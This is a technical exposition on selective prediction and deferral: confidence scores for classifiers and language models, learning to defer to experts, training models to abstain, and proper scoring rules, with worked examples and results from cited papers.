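An image classifier produces a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the largest result, the highest class probability, as their confidence score. If the probabilities are correct, one minus the largest equals the chance of error, which makes it a proper uncertainty score. It also requires no extra computation. But a single network is often overconfident on ambiguous inputs.

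A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities and uses the largest average as its confidence. If one of two networks gives "cat" 95% and the other gives "dog" 95%, the average for each is at most 50%, so disagreement between confident networks lowers the ensemble's confidence. The drawback is that ten networks need ten training runs.

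In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) gets a similar signal from one training run. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at intermediate stages of training. For a new input, the method compares the class each checkpoint predicts with the final network's prediction. A disagreement at checkpoint t out of T adds (t/T)ᵏ to the uncertainty score, so late disagreements count for more. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, an image on which only checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 disagree scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. If only checkpoints 3, 8 and 9 disagree on another image, it scores 0.09 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.54, so the system rejects the second image before the first.

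The reasoning is that networks learn easy cases early and then stop changing their predictions. If the predicted class for an input still flips late in training, several networks that fit the training data about equally well disagree about that input. Rabanser compared the methods on CIFAR-10, after matching their accuracy at full coverage. The table gives the error rate among answered images.

| Coverage | Highest class probability | Ensemble of ten | Checkpoints | Ensemble and checkpoints |
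|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 90% coverage, the choice of confidence score hardly matters. Below 70%, where a cautious system would operate, filtering more strictly by the highest class probability no longer lowers the error rate. The most confident 10% of answers have about the same error rate as the most confident 70%. This pattern depends on the data. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, all the scores perform about equally well at 30% coverage.

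Checkpoints take less compute to train than an ensemble but not less to use, since each new input has to pass through every checkpoint. Ten are enough if the system will reject no more than 30% to 50% of cases, and 25 to 50 work better if it will reject more. The signal is weaker if training settles quickly on nearly identical networks. Checkpoints from one run tend to stay close to one solution, while separately trained networks can reach different ones, which may be why combining the two works best.

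### Confidence scores for language models

Free text needs different methods, because a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" divide the probability between them, so a low probability for either wording doesn't imply doubt about the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty over meanings instead. The researchers sample ten answers to a question and group those that imply each other, as judged by a language model. Semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups, where p is a group's share of the answers.

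One of their examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes answers it correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). Suppose ten samples give the following answers.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Ten answers with one meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore withhold its answer here. Entropy over exact wordings would be 2.30 whenever all ten samples were worded differently, even if they meant the same thing. This calculation uses only counts. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its answers, and performs about equally well.

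Semantic entropy describes the question, not the particular answer. It is 0.90 whether the system shows the user G12C or G12D, although twice as many samples gave G12C. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case, it treated answers that gave a year as disagreeing with answers that gave a full date in the same year. Its main weakness is that it misses errors the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training data, because the entropy is then 0. The two-answer consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested has the same weakness.

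Kadavath and colleagues introduced another estimator, P(True), which uses the model's own judgement. The system shows the model the question, several sampled answers and the proposed answer, and asks whether the proposed answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word. This can in principle catch an error that the model makes consistently, if the model recognises a false answer more easily than it avoids giving one.

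A correctness probe uses a model's internal activations, rather than its stated confidence, to estimate whether its answer is right. Developers ask the model many questions with known answers, record its activations, and label each record by whether the answer was right. They then fit a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. Franc and colleagues supply the theory behind this method. They fit a score by minimising the average of (loss − score)², where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer. If 20 of 100 indistinguishable cases are errors, the score that minimises this average is 0.2, the true chance of error. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, the result is a proper uncertainty score for any model, however it was trained.

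They also propose training a model directly on how its score orders cases. For each error, their loss counts the cases that the score ranks as at least as uncertain, so a confident error adds more than a doubtful one. Dividing the total by the square of the number of cases gives the area that Traub and colleagues prefer for evaluation. If no scores are tied, this is between half and all of the usual area under the risk-coverage curve. Small adjustments to a model can't minimise a count, so developers use a smooth approximation in training.

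Farquhar and colleagues found that, across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe and for entropy over wordings. They tested open models from 2023 with up to 70 billion parameters. P(True) improved with model size, so the ranking may differ for current models. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no labelled examples.

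These methods extract information that the model learned in training, and later training can disturb it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested calibration at the level of meaning in models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models trained further as assistants were not reliably calibrated. This supports the claim that learning to predict text can produce usable probabilities. But most people use assistants, and developers can't assume that the probabilities remain usable after the further training.

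### Changing the threshold or the estimator

The main practical advantage of filtering afterwards is that one model can serve users with different tolerances for error. With the checkpoint score on CIFAR-10, the same network can answer 90% of cases with 3.5% errors, or 70% of cases with less than 1% errors. Franc and colleagues contrast this with methods that train with a fixed cost of rejection, which require retraining whenever that cost changes.

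Developers can also replace the confidence estimator without changing the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, recommend keeping the two separate. They report that accuracy training often damaged the model's own confidence signals, but that refitting a probe largely compensated for this. Checkpoint scores work for any existing model with saved checkpoints, even if its developers no longer have access to the training data.

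Filtering afterwards also simplifies evaluation because the filter never alters an answer. Developers can grade the answers once and use those grades to compare any number of confidence estimators at every threshold. They can also add a statistical guarantee when they choose the threshold, without changing the model.

Filtering by confidence doesn't improve the model's answers. If the model is wrong on 20% of cases, even a perfect filter has to send that 20% to the fallback.

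### The gap to an ideal selector

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real filters fall short. Their benchmark is an ideal selector that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. For a model with accuracy a, its accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

If a model is right 80% of the time, the ideal selector makes no errors up to 80% coverage and is 88.9% accurate at 90% coverage. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the accuracy a real system achieves at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms.

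| Term | Source of the shortfall | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input does not determine the right answer | Cleaner or repeated labels, if the labels are at fault |
| Approximation | The model's answers are worse than the best possible from the same input | A larger or better model |
| Ranking | The confidence score picks the wrong cases to answer | A better estimator |
| Sampling | There are too few test cases | More cases with known answers |
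| Training and shift | Training stopped short of the best fit, or the inputs have changed | Better optimisation, or adapting the model to new data |

The ranking term is the average chance of being right among the best possible selection of cases, minus the average among the cases the system actually answers.

The gap alone doesn't show whether the estimator is at fault, as two invented systems illustrate. Both models are right on 80% of all cases, and both systems answer 80% of cases. In the noisy system, every case has exactly an 80% chance of a right answer, and nothing in the input could improve on that. In the badly sorted system, the model is always right on 80% of cases and always wrong on the rest, but its confidence scores are random. Both systems are 80% accurate on the cases they answer, so both have a gap of 20 points. A better estimator would close the whole gap in the badly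 sorted system but none of it in the noisy one, where the ranking term is zero.

The five terms overlap, so they work better as a list of possible causes than as a breakdown of the gap. If a better model could have answered the hopeless cases in the badly sorted system, approximation and ranking each contribute 20 points, and their total is twice the actual gap. This calculation uses the paper's verbal definition of the approximation term, the shortfall from the best possible answer. The printed formula instead compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of one fixed label. For a model that always gives that label and is right 20% of the time, the formula gives zero and the bound fails.

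The experiments fit the general picture. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the area of the gap was 0.107 for Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to noise, but they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may also include hard questions with clear answers.

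They also describe a test for ranking errors that developers can run on their own models. Developers train a small network on the model's internal features to predict which answers are wrong, then check whether it does this more accurately than the model's own confidence score. If it does, the features contain information that the confidence score misses. On CIFAR-10, the small network gained almost nothing over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on a set of car photographs, it gained a lot over the highest class probability but little over an ensemble. The small network is a correctness probe, so developers who find a problem with this test can use the network as part of the fix.

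### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

Developers often respond to poor confidence scores by recalibrating them. They collect cases with known answers and fit a function φ that maps each score to the observed frequency of being right. If φ always rises with the score, then

score ≥ threshold exactly when φ(score) ≥ φ(threshold).

The system therefore answers the same cases at any given coverage. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.95 and two right ones score 0.90 and 0.70. Recalibration might change these to 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, which could be much closer to the actual accuracy on average, but the wrong answer still ranks first. Some methods make the ranking worse, such as histogram binning, which gives every score within a range the same new value, so the system can no longer rank those cases against each other.

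Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides all the logits by a number T before applying the softmax, which can change the order of cases only when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs.

| Logits | Highest probability at T = 1 | Highest probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

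At T = 1 the system accepts the input with logits −2, −3, −3 before the other input, and at T = 3 it reverses the order. A higher temperature gives more weight to competing classes whose logits are distant from the top one. The input with logits −2, −3, −3 has two such classes, while the other input has one close competing class and one very distant one.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because each pair of inputs changes order only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because a pair stays swapped after the temperature passes the crossing point. Their measurements are more convincing. On image classifiers and Gemma 3, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap about the same, while ensembles of five networks improved both.

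To change the ranking substantially, an estimator needs information about the individual case that the original score lacks. Ensembles get this information from other networks, checkpoint methods get it from earlier stages of training, and probes get it from internal activations. Even the predicted class can help. Recalibrating each numeral separately could improve the cheque reader's ranking, for the same reason that separate thresholds could help.

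### When a higher threshold does not lower the risk

Users expect a stricter threshold to make the remaining answers safer. Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers if and only if, for every pair of thresholds a < b, the answers with scores between a and b are no more accurate on average than those with scores above b. A band that breaks this condition is called an inversion zone.

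The proof takes one line of arithmetic. Let w be the share of the answers above a that are also above b. Then

accuracy above a = w × (accuracy above b) + (1 − w) × (accuracy between a and b).

Raising the confidence threshold lowers selective risk only if the newly discarded answers are less accurate than those that remain. Suppose 194 of the 200 answers scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 are right, as are 282 of the 300 scoring above 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the selective risk is 24 in 500, or 4.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases it to 18 in 300, or 6%. This could happen if the model assigns high confidence to a few common misconceptions.

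Meeting the condition doesn't make a score useful, since a constant score also meets it. In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, Doku used a model to assign each patient to a care pathway and found no inversion zones. Accuracy rose from 35% when the system handled every patient to 93% when it handled only 3% of them.

There was a clear failure in film recommendations, where the system predicted ratings from past ones. Its confidence score was the number of past ratings by the user or of the film, whichever was smaller. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in rating points as the system withheld more predictions.

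| Predictions withheld | Count of past ratings | Disagreement among five models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.024 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.023 | 1.014 | 1.028 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.008 | 1.026 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.003 | 1.024 |
| 20% | 1.034 | 1.004 | 1.025 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.001 | 1.028 |

The system did worse with the count as its score than if it had withheld nothing. Doku's explanation is that old ratings, even many of them, are little help in predicting what a user will like once their tastes have changed. The differences are small, but the rise to 1.035 is well outside the range that random withholding produced. Scoring by disagreement among five models instead removed almost all of the problem, even though the prediction model was of the same kind.

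Developers can look for inversion zones before deployment by sorting graded answers into bands and comparing each band with everything above it. The check is least reliable at the top of the scale. If the highest band contains only 100 graded answers and its true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors is more than one in three.

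## The case for training the decision to defer

A confidence filter leaves the predictor unchanged and estimates only how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers who train the decision to defer argue that whether to hand over a case also depends on who will receive it, which the model's confidence doesn't reflect. They also argue that a model with limited capacity should use it on the cases it will keep, rather than spread it over every case as training for accuracy does.

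These objections have different remedies. Developers can account for the recipient by adding a better deferral rule to a finished model, but they have to train the predictor and the deferral rule together to redirect the model's capacity.

### The best rule with a fallback

The earlier condition for deferring is simplest when every error costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If p and q are the chances that the model and the fallback are right on a case, and c is the cost of asking the fallback, the expected cost is 1 − p for answering and (1 − q) + c for deferring. Deferring is therefore better when

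q − p > c.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule has a lower expected loss. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) had already proved this for c = 0. A wrong decision increases the expected loss by the distance between q − p and c, so a mistake adds little to it when the two options are nearly equal.

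*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so a confidence filter would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its own uncertainty suggests. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, using 100 cases of each kind and c = 0.05.

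| | Melanoma without pigment | Illness the doctor knows well |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (p) | 70% | 70% |
| Doctor right (q) | 60% | 90% |
| q − p | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Cost if the model answers all 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost if the doctor takes all 100 | 45 | 15 |
| Better decision | Answer | Defer |

A confidence threshold can't separate the melanomas from the other cases, because the model is equally confident in both. The system must either answer all 200 cases or defer them all, and the total loss is 60 either way. Answering the melanomas and deferring the rest would reduce the loss to 45. Better calibration wouldn't help, since the model's confidence of 70% is already correct.

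Madras and colleagues proved that Chow's setting is the special case in which the fallback has the same expected loss on every input. That loss plus the penalty for consulting the fallback then equals a fixed penalty for rejection. To learn when to defer in the general case, where the fallback's expected loss can vary between inputs, they trained a model with two outputs, a prediction and a probability of deferring. The training loss averages the model's loss and the fallback's loss, weighted by that probability.

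One test of learning to defer used records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending. A second neural network stood in for the human decision-maker. It had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed its predictions for younger defendants 30% of the time, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The trained system deferred more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. Accuracy kept rising until the system deferred about 40% of cases. When the model was trained with a fixed penalty for each deferral instead, the first 10% of deferrals were not much more useful than the last 10%.

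### When the model's confidence is enough

Many deployed systems hand difficult cases from a small model to a larger one, and a simple confidence threshold often works well for this. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that a threshold on p gives the same results as the best rule if ranking cases by p puts them in the same order as ranking them by p − q. The two orders always match when q is constant, and they can also match when q varies. For example, suppose the small model's p falls from 0.95 to 0.50 as cases get harder, while the larger model's q falls from 0.98 to 0.80. The larger model's advantage then grows from 0.03 to 0.30, so the cases with the lowest confidence are also the ones where the larger model helps most.

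The condition fails when the second model is a specialist. In one experiment, the small model trained on all the ImageNet classes, while the larger one trained on every dog image and a varying fraction of the other images. When that fraction was 100%, knowing the larger model's confidence hardly improved the decisions. When it was 4% or 2%, the threshold sent the larger model many images without dogs, which it classified poorly, and a rule that compared both models' confidence did much better. Thresholds also did poorly when some classes had random labels. Both models could only guess on those classes, so the small model's low confidence led to pointless referrals.

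Comparing the two models' confidence requires running both, so deferral no longer saves computation. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the benefit of deferring from the first model's output alone. The target is 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. The network outperformed the confidence threshold in tests with specialists, random labels and a changed mix of classes. But when the second model had seen 8% of the other images, which made its strengths harder to predict, the network fitted its training cases and failed on new ones. If the first model's output contains no information about q, the best estimate of q is a constant, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

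So the model's confidence is often enough to decide when to hand over to a larger general-purpose model, but it is more likely to fail when the handover is to a specialist or a person whose skill is uneven. Developers don't have to retrain the predictor in either case. Someone who prefers filtering can accept this argument and add an estimate of q to the filter.

### Spending capacity on the cases that are kept

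In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) train a classifier and a rejection function together, with a penalty of 1 for an error and a smaller fixed penalty for a rejection. They agree that a threshold on the predictor's output is optimal for the best possible predictor, because its output reveals the true chance of error. But developers choose from a limited family of predictors, and even the best one in that family may not have an output that reveals the true chance of error.

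Their example uses points on a line. Suppose, for illustration, that cases lie evenly between 0 and 10. Cases above 6 are all positive, cases between 3 and 6 are all negative, and cases below 3 are an even mix. The classifier can only choose a cut-off and call everything above it positive. Its best cut-off is 6, which gets half the cases below 3 wrong, or 15% of all cases. If confidence is the distance from the cut-off, the classifier is most confident about cases near 0, where it is right only half the time. Rejecting the least confident 30% removes the cases between 4.5 and 7.5, all of which it classified correctly, so the selective risk rises from 15% to 21%. A separate function that rejects everything below 3 leaves no errors at the same coverage.

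Cortes and colleagues compared their method with a standard confidence-based one on seven small datasets, at equal rejection rates. With 3.6% of banknotes rejected, their method had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 4.4% for the standard one. With 70% of diabetes cases rejected, the rates were 4.3% and 11.2%. These results support using a separate rejection function, but not necessarily training it jointly with the classifier. In the example on the line, the best cut-off is 6 with or without rejection, and a probe trained afterwards to predict the classifier's errors could also learn to reject everything below 3.

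Mozannar and Sontag describe a situation in which the classifier itself has to change. The cases come from two groups, and a simple model can't fit both. An expert is always right on the larger group. In the invented version below, the model has to use one of two rules, and the expert guesses between two possible answers on the smaller group.

| | Larger group (60% of cases) | Smaller group (40%) | Model alone | Expert takes the larger group |
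|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 90% right | 60% right | 78% | 84% |
| Rule B | 60% right | 95% right | 74% | 98% |

Training for accuracy selects rule A, although rule B works far better with the expert. Even if a filter caught every error that rule A makes on the smaller group, the system would reach only 92% accuracy, because the expert would guess on those cases. The theorem by Franc and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes that a single predictor is best on every case.

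Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, apply the idea to deep networks that abstain without a particular fallback. They compare it to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who has studied only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who had to study all ten. Their network has a shared body and three outputs, namely a prediction, a selection score between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary prediction. The training loss is

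½ [selective risk + 32 × max(0, target coverage − coverage)²] + ½ [ordinary loss of the auxiliary prediction].

The squared term stops the network from lowering its risk by rejecting nearly everything. The auxiliary output has to predict every case during training and is not used afterwards. Without it, the network would concentrate on part of the data before it had learned useful features, and might settle on the wrong part. After training, developers use unlabelled cases to find the selection-score cutoff that gives the coverage they want.

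Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate network for each target coverage, then tested each network at the other coverages too. The table gives the error rate on the CIFAR-10 images that the networks answered.

| Coverage in use | Highest class probability | SelectiveNet trained for this coverage | SelectiveNet trained for 70% | SelectiveNet trained for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.65% | 2.43% |
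| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.88% | 0.79% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.51% |

With matching coverage, SelectiveNet made 16% to 24% fewer errors than an ordinary network with a threshold. The absolute differences are small. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet made about 22 errors among 7,000 images, compared with about 29 for the ordinary network. The last two columns are a rough test of the exam analogy. If the gain came from concentrating on the kept cases, the network trained for a given coverage should perform best at that coverage. But the network trained for 90% coverage did at least as well at 80% as the one trained for 80%, although at 70% it did clearly worse than the one trained for 70%, and worse than the ordinary network. Concentrating on the kept cases therefore explains at most part of the gain, and something else about the training may explain the rest.

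### A training loss for deferral

A system's errors are hard to minimise directly, because a small change to a network usually leaves the number of errors the same and so gives training no direction. Mozannar and Sontag solve this by treating deferral as an extra class. A network that sorts images into ten classes gets an eleventh output for deferring, and the softmax function turns all eleven outputs into shares s that add up to 1. For a case with the true label y, the loss is

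−log s(y) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer).

If the expert was wrong, the loss is the usual classification loss. If the expert was right, the network can lower the loss by raising the share of either the true class or deferral, but the shares must add up to 1. Let q be the probability that the expert is right. Averaged over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each class has a share of (its true probability)/(1 + q) and deferral has a share of q/(1 + q). Because the denominators are equal, deferral has the largest share exactly when q exceeds the probability of the most likely class. This is the best rule when deferring carries no extra penalty (c = 0).

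Suppose that an image shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. If the expert labels 80% of such images correctly, the shares are 0.39 for "cat", 0.17 for "dog" and 0.44 for deferring, so the system defers. If the expert labels only 60% correctly, the share for "cat" is 0.44 and the share for deferring is 0.38, so the system answers "cat".

A training loss is consistent if minimising it perfectly also gives the best possible classifier and deferral rule, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. The mixture loss that Madras and colleagues use is not consistent in general. When Mozannar and Sontag tried their own version of it on CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so answering gave a lower loss than deferring.

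The consistency proof does not extend to models that can represent only some functions, which are the models that motivate joint training. If a model could represent any function, its best classifier would be the same with or without an expert, and developers could add the deferral rule afterwards. The experimental results are in line with this gap in the proof. In 200 trials with simple linear models and two groups of cases, the consistent loss did no better than comparing separate confidence estimates for the model and the expert. A modified loss, which stopped training the classifier on cases that the expert got right, did 6.4 percentage points better.

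For models restricted to a particular family, a more relevant property is that minimising the loss finds a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, if the family contains such a pair. Mao (2025) reports in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* that later work showed Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) proposes losses meant to have both this property and Bayes consistency.

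Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on chest X-rays, using simulated radiologists whose accuracy depended on whether the X-ray showed a support device. One was always right when there was a device and 70% right otherwise. Joint training did best over the full range of coverage, followed by separate confidence estimates for the model and the radiologist, and then by the model's confidence alone. Joint training's lead over the model's confidence alone was roughly twice its lead over the separate estimates. This suggests that about half of the benefit came from accounting for the radiologist's strengths, which doesn't require joint training.

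### Training language models to abstain

Methods that train language models to abstain usually don't account for the fallback. The model learns to say that it doesn't know, and the training is the same no matter who answers the question instead. In terms of the rule above, this treats q as a constant, so the decision to abstain depends only on the model's own chance of being right.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because it trains the model to produce the right answer even to questions beyond its knowledge. The method first asks the model every training question once. If the model's answer matches the reference answer, the method adds "I am sure" to the reference answer in the training data, and otherwise "I am unsure". It then fine-tunes the model on these extended answers. In use, the model answers and then completes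 a statement about whether it is sure. Combining the probabilities of the answer and the statement gives a confidence score, so the main version of R-Tuning lets the developer choose the threshold. A variant replaces the answer itself with an expression of uncertainty.

Another version sorts the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers label the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. The table compares both versions with ordinary fine-tuning for LLaMA-13B, an open model from 2023, using average precision. To calculate this, the answers are ranked from most to least confident. At each right answer, the share of answers that are right so far is recorded, and average precision is the mean of those shares. "New topics" are subjects that the researchers left out of the training data.

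| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, with confidence from ten samples | R-Tuning | R-Tuning, labels from ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (simple facts), trained topics | 94.0 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 64.1 | 69.1 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions), trained topics | 51.9 | 58.7 | 68.9 | 66.0 |
| MMLU, new topics | 67.4 | 70.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 |

Measuring confidence from ten samples is a form of filtering afterwards, and both versions of R-Tuning beat it on every test. With the smaller LLaMA-7B, however, ordinary fine-tuning beat R-Tuning on new ParaRel topics by 78.1 to 74.6. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, and the R-Tuning version with labels from ten samples was generally more accurate. The scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from better confidence.

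On three sets of unanswerable questions, such as ones with false premises, the 13-billion-parameter model refused to answer 96% to 98% of them after R-Tuning and 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that refused every question would score 100% on these sets.

The labels are also crude. A model that guesses on questions with four options will be right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning then trains it to express certainty in those answers. The labels reflect which questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, and this may change during fine-tuning.

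Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels, because it scores what the model does at each stage of training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Chow's scheme with L = 1, so abstaining has a higher expected score than answering when the chance of being right is below one half. The model gives several responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group average.

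Suppose that right answers earn +1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0, and that a group of eight responses has two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −3/8, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +3/8 and the abstention becomes less likely. The model learns to abstain on questions that it usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling those questions in advance. If abstentions earned −1, like errors, every response in a group of only abstentions and errors would earn the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from it. In training with that two-level reward, abstention soon almost disappeared.

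The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B answering factual questions from the CRAG dataset with access to retrieved documents. The abstention rates and selective risks below are calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
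| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

Compared with the two-level reward, TruthRL halved the number of wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by less than 4 percentage points. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time. Averaged over four question sets without retrieval, it reduced wrong answers from the untrained model's 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%.

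This comparison is strong evidence against using the two-level reward to train a model that answers unaided, but weaker evidence against filtering, because nobody filtered the accuracy-trained model. At TruthRL's coverage of 76%, an ideal filter on the accuracy-trained model would have a selective risk of 21%, and a random filter would have 40%. TruthRL's 26% is close to the ideal, but filtering with a good probe might also come close.

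### When the fallback or the stakes change

To estimate q, developers need records of the fallback's decisions on cases with known answers. Mozannar and Sontag conclude from their error bounds that learning to defer to a fallible expert takes more data than learning to reject with a fixed penalty. They also tested an approach that needs less expert data on CIFAR-10, with an expert simulated from real people's labels. They trained a network on the expert's answers for 5,000 images to predict when the expert errs, then used its predictions for the other 50,000. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for separate confidence estimates and 95.2% for the expert alone. But it deferred 48% of images, compared with 21% for the separate estimates, and the test included no penalty for deferring. With a realistic penalty for each referral, the ranking could easily reverse.

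A learned estimate of q can also go out of date. Suppose the doctor in the melanoma example takes a course and becomes 90% accurate on melanomas without pigment. The system will keep answering those cases itself with 70% accuracy. It will collect no evidence of the doctor's improvement because the doctor no longer sees such cases. Developers would have to refer some at random to detect it. Recent work on fallbacks that change includes *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

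Such changes do more harm after joint training, because the training may have sacrificed the predictor's accuracy on the cases it was meant to defer. In the two-group example, if the expert is unavailable for a day, rule B gets 74% of cases right, compared with 78% for rule A.

The other main objection is that training fixes how willing the model is to answer. This is only partly true of methods that produce a score, including SelectiveNet and Mozannar and Sontag's network, because developers can still move the threshold, and accuracy falls mainly when they move it far. A model that abstains in words has no such threshold. To change how often a TruthRL model abstains, Wei and colleagues retrained it with a different reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds (1 + a)/2.

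| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if p exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model responded sensibly to the higher reward. Between the last two rows, it withheld answers to another 9.7% of questions, and right answers fell by 6.1 points. If the runs otherwise gave the same answers, 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, which is within the 50% to 75% that Chow's rule predicts. But each row required training a separate model, whereas a filter would need only a new threshold.

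Even a single level of caution may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Wei and colleagues built their own version of R-Tuning, which replaces the answer with "I don't know" on training questions that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83% of them. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

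## Abstention as a rewarded choice or as a reported confidence

In training methods such as TruthRL, abstaining is one of the actions that earn a reward. Alternatively, the model can answer every question and report how likely its answer is to be right, and whoever deploys it can set the confidence threshold below which to defer. This requires training to reward accurate confidence reports more than ones that are too high or too low.

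### Scoring rules that reward an honest report

Suppose a model gives an answer and reports a confidence r between 0 and 1. A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of report and outcome. Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a better expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

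The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest at r = p. If p is 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has 0.25 and a report of 1 has 0.30. Using the plain distance instead of its square gives a rule that isn't proper. With p at 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1, so a model trained on it learns to exaggerate its confidence.

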